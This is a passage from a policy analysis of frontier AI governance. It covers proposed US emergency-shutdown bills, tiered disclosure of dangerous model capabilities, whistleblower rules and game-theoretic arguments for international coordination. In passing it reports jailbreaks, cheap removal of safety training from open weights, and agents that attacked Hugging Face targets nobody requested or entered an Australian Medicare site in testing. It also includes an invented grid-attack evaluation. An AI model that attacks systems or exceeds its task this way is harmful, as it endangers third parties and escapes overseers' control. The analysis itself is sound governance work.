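None of these bills was law in early December. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The revised text had not appeared by 29 November, so the emergency procedure could still change. The Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ended in January, which left very little time.

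The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was also still a bill. Any of the three that has not passed when the new Congress begins will have to be reintroduced. The Kill Switch Act may then have better prospects, because Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership, which will help set the chamber's agenda.

### Speed and due process

An official who has to wait for a hearing may act too late. If a jailbreak has a 3% chance of causing $10 billion of damage over the next 30 days, the expected loss is $300 million, or $10 million a day, so a two-week wait would allow about $140 million of expected damage. If the chance is only 0.03%, the expected damage over those two weeks is $1.4 million, which is probably less than the cost of disabling a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Officials will rarely know the probability this precisely when they have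 to decide.

The law could manage this uncertainty by allowing immediate orders but requiring them to be narrow and quickly reviewed. Officials could have required Anthropic to block the suspected technique while it tested Amazon's claim, and an independent judge could have examined the order within a week. The FRONTIER Act permits narrow orders but doesn't require the Secretary to choose the least restrictive one that would work, and it lets the Secretary pick the hearing officer.

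That choice also increases the risk of political use. A government could restrict a critic's model and leave a supporter's similar model alone, or threaten suspension to win concessions on an unrelated issue. The bill would let the Secretary act even if the Under Secretary for AI Security disagreed. That office may also have few experts who could disagree, given the weaknesses that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes.

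Written reasons and notice to Congress would make abuse harder to hide, but the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. A provisional order might therefore stay out of public view for all 45 days unless the developer or Congress disclosed it. The bill lets courts hear constitutional challenges to the emergency power itself at any time, but it does not clearly extend this to claims that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a company for its opinions. Congress should allow an immediate challenge on that ground, because a company could suffer serious losses in 45 days even if it eventually won.

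The reports that lead to an order also need checking. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little reason to invent a problem with Fable 5. A direct competitor could gain more from a suspension, so a technical team should try to reproduce the reported behaviour on both the model in question and its rivals. In the June case, this might have taken hours or days.

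### Defenders, researchers and open weights

Restricting a cyber model can hurt the people the restriction is meant to protect. Project Glasswing's partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks in June, even though they were using it to find flaws in important software. Criminals could still use other models, and attackers who already knew about a flaw had more time before someone fixed it. Anthropic's new classifier also interrupts ordinary programming and debugging, which is a smaller but longer-lasting harm.

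Emergency orders should therefore normally exempt vetted defenders, outside safety researchers and the staff repairing the model, unless their own access is part of the danger. The FRONTIER Act allows for this because it includes a power to restrict particular groups. Staged access would make the exemptions practical, since the developer would already know which accounts to leave active.

None of these powers lets a government retrieve weights that the public has downloaded. A FRONTIER Act order would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, but an independent user with a copy could keep using it. The bill extends orders to modified versions and to later models trained on a restricted model's output, but they still would not bind independent users. The Kill Switch Act's controls work only on servers that the company operates.

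Safeguards in published weights are also easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing power. That model is older and much weaker than today's most capable models, and developers may find safeguards that are harder to remove. Even so, testing the original release cannot show how an altered copy will behave.

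A law for the highest capability tier would therefore have to deal with open weights before they are published. It could require the developer to show that a model stays below the dangerous thresholds even after testers have tried to remove its safeguards. If the model were first offered only as a hosted service, outsiders could find abilities the developer had missed while the developer could still withdraw it. Delaying or blocking publication would be a substantial loss, because open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages and study it without the developer's permission. Applying the requirement only to models with capabilities like those of Astra or Mythos would leave most open-weight research unaffected.

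## Who should be told what a model can do?

The developer of a frontier model usually learns what the model can do before anyone else. Officials need this information to decide whether to restrict the model, customers need it to decide whether to buy, and the people who run hospitals and power grids need it to prepare for attacks. Criminals and rival developers can use some of it too, so lawmakers have to decide how much each group receives.

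### Four kinds of information

A finding about a dangerous ability can include four kinds of information: that the ability exists, how well the model performs, the method used to bring the ability out (such as prompts, tools or extra training), and the harmful output, such as a working exploit. The table shows what each group would gain if a developer published this information.

| | Public | Defenders | Rival developers | Attackers |
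|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A warning | Time to prepare | Evidence that the ability is achievable | A reason to seek out or steal the model |
| Performance | A way to compare models | A sense of how urgent the threat is | A target to beat | Help in choosing a model |
| Method | Little directly, though scientists can repeat the test | A way to test their own safeguards | A shortcut to the same ability | Instructions for misusing a model they can already reach |
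| Harmful output | Almost nothing | The details they need to fix a particular flaw | Possible training data | A usable weapon |

The information in the top two rows is the most useful to the public, while attackers would gain most from the bottom two. A law could therefore require developers to publish that an ability exists and how well the model performs, but let them withhold most methods and outputs. Developers should also publish the conditions needed to interpret a success rate, such as the number of attempts and the cost of each. They can usually do this without revealing the prompts.

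*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers disclose different amounts of detail to different groups. Only governments would learn about training runs, model architecture and planned uses. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, evidence of dangerous abilities, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses. To prevent free-riding, a developer would receive this information only if it also shared its own.

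Kolt and colleagues accept that these categories overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces risk, but it also makes the model more valuable, so rivals would want the technique. Their plan to send evidence of dangerous abilities to other developers has a similar problem if the evidence includes the method. Rivals could instead learn that the ability exists and which safeguards worked, and receive the method only if they needed it to test their own models.

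### What may a company withhold?

The American texts let a developer publish a document with parts removed. The EU mostly requires the developer to send its safety reports to officials, who must keep them confidential. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) explains that the Act sends more sensitive information to narrower audiences.

| | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | California SB 53 (in force) | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act (in force) |
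|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for secrecy | Trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Trade secrets and other intellectual property, investigations, public and national security |
| Justification | Developer must describe each redaction and give the reason | Same, unless the explanation would itself reveal too much | Same as California | None required by the confidentiality article |
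| Who still sees the full text | Under Secretary of Commerce; verifiers and auditors | No official automatically | No official automatically | AI Office, and experts the Commission appoints |
| How long it is kept | Five years; audit reports for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years | Five years | Five years | Officials must delete data they no longer need |

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, allows only "necessary" redactions. The state doesn't automatically receive the unredacted documents, so officials would have to open an investigation to find out whether a redaction was necessary. Martinez points out in a law review article that the right to redact covers only published documents. A company therefore can't use it to black out an incident report to the state, but the state has no general right to the full safety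 tests either.

New York nearly adopted a stricter disclosure rule than California's. The version of its RAISE Act signed in December 2025 required developers to give unredacted safety protocols to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, instead copies California's rule, so a developer only has to keep the unredacted version.

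The FRONTIER Act is better in this respect, because a developer that redacts a publication would have to send the Under Secretary the full copy. But the House text also allows redactions to protect "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that the state laws lack. This could justify hiding how a classifier works, but a company could also use it to hide that the classifier misses half of all attacks, which a buyer needs to know.

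The bill also treats redactions in a developer's own reports more leniently than those in a verifier's. Redactions to a verifier's report must be "reasonably necessary", and federal or participating state officials can ask the Under Secretary to review any that seem too broad, with a decision due in 30 days. The bill provides no such review for developers' reports on their own models. Its rules for annual audits also seem to conflict. One clause gives officials the audit report with redactions, but another requires the developer to send them an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

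Another clause lets a developer delay its public report on a model if, for security reasons, it has released the model only under confidentiality obligations. The Under Secretary would receive the report at once, but the public might not learn that the model existed. This could be reasonable for a few weeks while selected companies fix their software. But the clause has no time limit, so a developer could supply a powerful model to chosen customers for years without publishing the report.

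California exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The public will instead get an annual summary that leaves out names. Because there are only a few large developers, a summary that hides their identities may be too vague to be useful.

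In the EU, the people who receive the information must keep it confidential. This duty, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, covers the Commission and anyone else who helps to apply the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detailed procedures. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can require the company to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. This stops the company from learning which dangers officials suspect or preparing the model for the same test next time.

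### One finding for four readers

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a replica of an electricity company's network. With a special planning prompt and three software tools, the model plans and carries out an attack that cuts the simulated power in 12 of 40 attempts. With an ordinary prompt, it succeeds in 2 of 40. Two of the successful attacks use a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access product that electricity companies in several countries have installed. This example and the four reports below are invented.

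The public version:

> In tests on a replica of an electricity company's network, our model planned and carried out an attack that cut the power. It succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts, without human help and against a network that nobody was defending. We have limited its advanced cyber functions to vetted users. We are withholding the prompts, tools and attack plans because they would help attackers. An independent verifier has the full results.

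The version for the verifier:

> The 12 successes used the planning prompt and tools in Annex A. An ordinary prompt succeeded in 2 of 40 attempts. Annex B has all 80 transcripts, including the failures. With our safeguards switched on, the attack succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts, which we describe in Annex C. You can repeat any of these tests at our offices.

The version for the home regulator:

> The model can attack a poorly defended electricity company without human help. It succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts without safeguards and 3 of 40 with them. Two attacks used an unfixed flaw in a remote-access product, and we told the manufacturer on 4 May. About 200 vetted organisations can use the cyber functions. We plan to release them more widely on 1 June. Your staff can read the transcripts on a secure system.

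The warning that the home government sends abroad:

> An AI model has found a flaw in a remote-access product that some of your electricity companies use. An attacker could use the flaw to cut power. The manufacturer is preparing a fix. Until it is ready, please have these companies block outside connections to the product and check their logs for unexpected logins. We have no evidence of a real attack.

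The public version includes the success rate because customers can use it to compare models and attackers can do little with it. It omits the flaw, which the developer could disclose once the manufacturer has fixed it. The verifier needs the method and the failed attempts to tell whether the developer chose a weak test. The regulator must make a decision before 1 June, so its version focuses on who has access and how well the safeguards work.

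The foreign government receives enough to protect its power supply but not enough to reproduce the attack. Even this warning carries some risk, because a hostile government could look for the same flaw and use it against someone else. A government that also regulates the model would need something closer to the home regulator's version. SB 53 does not provide for sending incident reports to foreign governments. Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

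### The arguments over secrecy

The best argument for limiting disclosure is the risk of misuse. If a jailbreak works on a model that millions of people can use, publishing the prompt lets all of them use the jailbreak. Publication can also encourage theft, because a government that reads about an unusually capable model learns whose weights are worth stealing. News of a breakthrough may also push rivals to shorten their own testing, but this argument seems the weakest, since developers already advertise their models' abilities to attract customers and investors. A company that publicises a record programming score cannot easily claim that publishing its hacking score would start a race.

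However, companies can also use secrecy to hide their failures. According to an article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), developers can obstruct the AI Act's transparency duties by claiming that basic functions are proprietary. Scientists also cannot check a result if they don't know how the company got it. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99% of harmful requests, but redacts the requests. If they were all crude ones, such as "write me a virus", the figure would be little help in predicting how the model would respond to a skilled attacker. Yet a hospital might buy the model because of that figure, and a legislator might decide that stricter rules were unnecessary.

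An outsider can sometimes check a claim without making the method public. When the Commission seeks to fine a company, its new regulation lets a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the evidence without redactions. They may not pass it on, even to the company that hired them. For three years after the investigation, they must report if they go to work for that company or a competitor. A law could use the same arrangement for safety claims, letting a few independent scientists read the method and publish only whether it supports the result.

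Redactions should also expire. A prompt that works on today's model may be useless after two years, but neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act sets a date for publishing what a company redacts. They require the company to keep the information for at least five years, after which it could usually delete the only full copy.

### Secret reasons for a public restriction

Governments withhold capability information too. The US government did not publish its evidence for the June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Anthropic still had no clear explanation when the controls ended.

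Anthropic therefore supplied most of the technical detail, although it had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem. Zafar also notes that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk. Some readers could reasonably suspect that the restriction was part of its dispute with the Pentagon, and the government had published no evidence otherwise.

The government may have had intelligence it could not reveal. But it could have published how serious the jailbreak was, whether its own staff had reproduced it and what Anthropic had to fix, all without releasing the prompts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public would have received a written explanation, but probably only after the restriction ended.

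### Lessons from software flaws

Security researchers have argued about disclosure for decades. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and publishes later. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, gives manufacturers 90 days to release a fix. If they meet the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the fix.

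The deadline matters because a manufacturer has less reason to fix a flaw quickly if it expects the flaw never to be made public. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made a software company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

Coordinated disclosure suits jailbreaks fairly well. A researcher can report the technique, the developer can train a classifier to block it, as Anthropic did in June, and the researcher can then publish. It fails when no fix exists. A developer cannot remove an ability from weights that people have already downloaded, and it cannot repair the power grids and banks that its AI might attack. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) similarly warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers should not simply copy the disclosure norms of computer security.

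AI also strains the original system. Zafar reports that Mythos Preview found flaws, some of them 27 years old, in every major operating system and web browser. If a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in one product and the manufacturer can fix ten a week, it will have fixed only about 130 after 90 days. Publishing the other 870 on schedule would mostly help attackers. For a batch that large, the deadline should probably depend on how dangerous each flaw is and how fast the manufacturer can reasonably work.

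### Lessons from dangerous biology

In 2011, two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. That December, an American advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientists with a good reason to know those details would receive them separately.

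Nobody had built a system for doing this. Officials had to work out who would qualify, who would decide, and how to stop the details from leaking. Many influenza experts argued that health authorities needed to know the mutations so that they could watch for them in wild birds. In March 2012, the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared within months.

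Graded disclosure of AI capabilities could fail in the same way unless governments choose the recipients and set up secure channels before they need them. But an AI company may prefer silence and can decide what officials see, whereas the flu researchers wanted to publish and the board had their full papers. Repeating the flu work also took a specialised laboratory and years of training, but someone with access to a model may need only the right prompt, which is a reason to be stricter about sharing AI methods. The danger from an AI finding can also pass sooner, because a developer can change or withdraw a hosted model, while the facts about a virus stay true.

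### Protection for whistleblowers

Often only a company's own staff know that a redaction hides a failure. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. As a California State Assembly analysis notes, they complained that AI companies had only weak obligations to share information about the risks.

SB 53 specifically protects some of these employees. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the statute or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to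 anyone who uses it.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a false safety claim in another team's report might not qualify. She could rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, not warnings about a danger that breaks no law. Contractors don't qualify because lawmakers removed them from the bill before it passed, according to a California Legislature analysis. EU whistleblower law, which now covers violations of the AI Act, does protect contractors.

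SB 53 also limits its special protection to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate. The law does not mention outside evaluators, so it might not have helped the two OpenAI employees who believed they had lost their jobs because of their contact with evaluators.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version of New York's law omits the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also has none, and it could weaken California's because it would displace state laws that impose duties on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks. California could argue that its rules protect disclosures by employees, not by developers, but a court might disagree. Congress could settle the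 matter by adding federal protection for employees and contractors who report to the government or to a licensed verifier.

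## Why might one country's rules fall short?

The United States can regulate OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has little power over a Chinese developer that sells nothing to Americans. Australia and Germany cannot regulate a test that an American company runs in its own laboratory. Governments may therefore need to agree on some duties for developers, although such agreements take a lot of time and effort to negotiate.

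Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) give four reasons for international rules in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*: harm that crosses borders, companies moving to places with lax rules, unequal capacity to regulate, and incompatible rules. They apply these to nine areas of AI policy and find strong benefits from international rules in five: model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management, oversight of companies that supply computing power, and tracing where content came from. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, bias and the distribution of chips. In its summary of the same title, the Centre for Future Generations, one of the paper's partner organisations, recommends national or less international rules for those four areas.

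### The four reasons, applied to the most capable models

The strongest reason seems to be that harm can cross borders. For example, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian Medicare website during a test that Australia had no part in. A government that counts only the harm to its own people will require too few safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs the developer's home country $1 billion and prevents $4 billion of expected damage worldwide, a fifth of it at home. The home country would avoid only $800 million of damage, so such a government would not require the safeguard, even though the world would be $3 billion better off. The argument is weaker for the largest catastrophes. If the same safeguard prevented $10 billion of expected damage, the home country's share would be $2 billion, and its government would have enough reason to act alone.

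Companies can also arrange their business so that weaker rules apply, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. The paper *AI regulation* models this as a three-step game. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or try to evade the rules, and the government then either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. United Nations University warns that poorly coordinated rules could lead to a race to the bottom on safety.

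A frontier developer would find it hard to move, however, because it needs enormous data centres. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times. A small company that distils an existing model can move much more easily, since it needs little hardware. At the frontier, the larger danger is probably that a government weakens its rules because a developer threatens to move or invest elsewhere.

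Differences in regulators' capacity matter more for frontier models than for most products because so few people can test these models. Even the EU had to wait months for access to Mythos, and many countries that use frontier models have nothing comparable to its AI Office. But this is mainly a reason to share test results, since a regulator can use the findings of a capable institute in another country without adopting the same law.

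Incompatible national rules cause the least trouble for developers of the most capable AI. One country may class a system as low risk and another as high risk, so the developer has to repeat its assessments, as *Position* (2026), a paper on technical standards for AI, points out. A company that spends billions of dollars on training can afford this more easily than a small one. But repeated tests take up scarce evaluators' time, and governments that define incidents differently will struggle to combine their records and spot a pattern. The paper proposes a shared, machine-readable way to describe AI risks, for use alongside national laws. It also warns that standards can entrench large firms unless they are open and cheap to follow.

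### A game between two countries

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, adds that competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose countries A and B must each either restrain their AI developers or let them race. In the table, higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

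| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| A races | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

If country B restrains its developers, country A gets a payoff of 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 3, although each would get 6 if both held back.

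Verification can change this. Suppose the two countries agree to hold back, and B has a probability *p* of catching A's cheating early enough to start racing too. On average, cheating gives A

10 × (1 − *p*) + 3 × *p* = 10 − 7*p*

which is less than 6 if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect. But they have to be better when the prize is bigger. If racing alone were worth 20, B would need to catch cheating more than 82% of the time.

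Repeated dealings can also make restraint worthwhile. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, and any cheating leads both countries to race from then on. They can expect ten rounds, so continued restraint is worth 60 to each. A country that cheats in the first round gets 10, then 3 in each of an expected nine more rounds, for a total of 37. If the chance of another round is only 30%, restraint is worth about 8.6 and cheating about 11.3. A country will therefore be reluctant to cooperate if it expects one side to win for good. President Trump seems to see the contest this way, saying in The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that there will be a winner and a loser, with no "second place".

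A country may also believe that racing would harm it, for instance if its own developers lost control of a model. If the expected loss is 5, racing alone is worth 5 instead of 10, less than the 6 from mutual restraint. Racing when the other country also races is worth −2, less than the 0 from holding back. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the other country does, and two countries that both believe this don't need an agreement.

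But if B is already racing, much of the danger may exist anyway, and A's racing might add a loss of only 2. (This leaves out the harm that B's racing does to A, which A suffers either way.) Racing is then worth 1 to A and holding back is worth nothing, so A races if it expects B to race, but still holds back if it expects B to hold back. Even two governments that fear losing control could then end up racing because neither trusts the other. Verification would help a great deal, since each would keep an agreement if it could see the other keeping it.

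The game treats each country as a single decision-maker, but an American government might want restraint while an American company does not. It also allows only two extreme choices, although developers can slow down a little. It leaves out the two sides' unequal starting positions and the other countries that may join the race.

The value of winning is uncertain. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities a country would lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a small lead in models should decide a contest that also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. If winning the race is worth 5 instead of 10, both countries can hold back without an agreement. A government may also think the dangers are imaginary, in which case it might value mutual restraint at 2, less than the 3 it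 gets when both countries race. Evidence about the dangers might change its mind, but an inspection system would not.

### How long could a national restriction hold?

A restriction in one country works only until developers elsewhere can offer the same ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute found two Chinese models to be four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If the United States withheld a new cyber ability from the public starting on 1 January, a similar ability might be available elsewhere between May and August.

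These figures also limit how much time a leading country could gain by slowing down alone. Suppose a rival is four months behind and keeps working at its usual pace. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up in four months. If the leader continues at half speed, the rival takes eight months, but the leader makes four months' worth of progress in that time, so its work is again delayed by four months. In general, if the gap is *g* months and the leader works at a fraction *s* of its usual speed:

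time until the rival catches up = *g* / (1 − *s*)

delay gained by then = (1 − *s*) × *g* / (1 − *s*) = *g*

The leader can delay its progress by only the length of its lead before others catch up, however gradually it slows down. On these estimates, that is four to seven months.

Neither figure measures how fast a rival would move if the leader slowed down. Trailing developers can learn from the leader's published methods and train on its models' answers, so a slower leader gives them less to copy. If the rival's pace fell by half, a leader that stopped would have eight months before the rival caught up.

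The figures may also be misleading for other reasons. Equal test scores do not prove equal ability, because a developer can tune a model to a test. Comparisons of released models leave out any models the leading companies have not released. Epoch AI's estimate is about open-weight models in general, so it does not measure the gap between two countries, and the UK institute's result does not cover biology or AI research. Neither figure measures computing capacity. If the United States really has five times as much capacity, a Chinese developer whose model matched an American one might still be able to run far fewer copies.

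### The 2026 calls for a coordinated slowdown

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment among the signatories.

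The lead lawmakers behind three state frontier AI laws made a similar appeal in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Although they had every reason to defend their own statutes, they thought something more was necessary. But they addressed the companies, and an agreement among American companies would not bind a foreign one.

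In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack pursued targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so in his view "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

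A year or two is much longer than the lead of four to seven months, which helps explain why Amodei wants other countries involved. His plan begins with embedded evaluators at each company, moves on to common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. American competition law, for example, restricts agreements between rivals to limit output.

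Amodei does not want a slowdown that lets China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. If these measures lengthen the American lead, the United States could slow down for longer without being overtaken. Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still wanted coordination with China and export controls.

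China has reason to distrust that combination. Anthropic argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and that their advantage depends largely on computing power. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep the United States dominant. A Chinese official could accept Amodei's warning about dangerous agents and still suspect that his plan would lock in an American lead.

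Trump opposed the calls from the start. On 13 September, he said he worried about giving up America's advantage over China, and that winning would help address the risks, according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details. He also called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax". Asked on 29 September about cooperating with China, he replied that he hadn't wanted to do anything because the United States was ahead.

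The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* describes two other opponents. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks people exaggerate the risks. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors. Sacks also argued that a company frightened by its own unreleased model can slow down without anyone's permission, and has a selfish reason to, since it could owe huge sums if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack.

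Sacks is partly right. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without an order, and the fear of lawsuits gives companies some reason to care about harm to others. But a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns, and a voluntary delay helps less if a competitor releases a similar model. Trump's argument is strongest if the danger is a hostile government misusing a lead in AI. It is weaker if the danger is an accident, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a leading American company. A bigger lead could reduce the danger of accidents only if the United States used some of it to be more careful.

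### The case for acting alone

The best argument for acting alone is that few countries host frontier developers. The United States could regulate most of the leading ones without asking another government. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that the United States therefore has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements. It adds that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. If both points are right, a country that waits for a binding agreement may wait for years while its own companies operate under weak rules.

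A country without frontier developers can still impose duties on foreign ones as a condition of selling in its market. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in the EU. It will probably accept a testing duty that costs $200 million. But if the EU demanded a worldwide delay to the model that would cost $15 billion, the developer would do better to leave the European market. Europe could then lose access to the model while remaining exposed to attacks by people who use it elsewhere. Market access therefore works best for enforcing duties that cost a developer much less than the market is worth to it.

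National rules can also spread. New York closely copied California's SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same compute threshold as California. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should focus on domestic rules that other countries could later adopt. Chances for international cooperation may be brief, and a country with a working system is more likely to be ready for them. The paper also argues for private governance organisations because they can work across borders more easily than governments. These are good reasons to start with domestic rules, but the examples of copying all come from within the United States, and China may be much less willing to adopt an American system.

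### Which duties work in one country?

| Duty | What one country can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Secure weights and isolated tests | Make theft and escapes less likely at its own developers | The same precautions in foreign laboratories |
| Evaluations | Test the models it can access | Access to foreign models before release |
| Incident reports | Learn what happened at companies under its law | Warnings about foreign incidents that affect it |
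| Staged access and emergency orders | Keep a hosted model away from dangerous users | Similar limits on equivalent foreign models |
| Limits on open weights | Stop its own developers from publishing dangerous models | A similar rule wherever else such models exist |
| Limits on the pace of development | Gain about as much delay as its lead allows | Restraint by its closest rivals |

Security, isolation and testing are worth requiring even if no other country requires them. Suppose two countries each have a 1% chance per year of an AI escape that causes a disaster, for a combined risk of about 2%. If one country cuts its own risk to 0.2%, the total falls to about 1.2%, even if the other country does nothing. These duties cost money, but they do not require a developer to give up its lead. Incident reports also help at home, and a government can warn foreign victims without a treaty.

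Staged access and limits on open weights are useful even if only one country imposes them, but they lose much of their effect once an equivalent model is available abroad. The months before that happens still give defenders a head start. When a government imposes such a restriction, it should plan for the end of that period, for instance by giving hospitals and electricity companies early access to the model.

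A limit on the pace of development is the hardest duty for one country to sustain alone. If a country kept the limit for longer than its lead over a less careful rival, the rival would reach the dangerous capability first. Congress could write the limit into law now but suspend its strictest part until the other leading countries adopted an equivalent. American developers would then know what to prepare for, and other governments would know what they would get in return for restraint.

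## What would binding international coordination require, and how could it be checked?

An international agreement is binding when it places legal duties on the states that join. Each state usually needs a domestic law to pass those duties on to its developers. As of early December 2026, no such agreement limited the training or release of frontier models, though governments had taken smaller steps. The table lists six possible duties, starting with the least demanding for states.

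| Duty | What a state gives up | What existed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of incidents | Secrecy about its companies' failures | A US–China channel, agreed in principle |
| Share evaluation methods | Some knowledge of how it tests models | A network of national AI institutes |
| Recognise each other's assessments | The chance to repeat every test itself | Joint tests by a few institutes |
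| Apply common thresholds | Some freedom to choose which models it regulates | A 2024 pledge in Seoul to work on shared risk thresholds |
| Admit inspectors | Control over who sees its data centres | Proposals |
| Cap or halt development | The chance to get ahead of a rival | Proposals |

None of the arrangements in the last column places a legal duty on a developer. The later duties also depend on the earlier ones. For example, two states cannot apply a common capability threshold until they agree how to test for the capability.

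### The channel between the United States and China

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at their Washington summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for incidents. The American fact sheet calls the subject "super intelligence" and says the next exchange "will occur by November 2026", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the same two commitments but calls the subject artificial intelligence.

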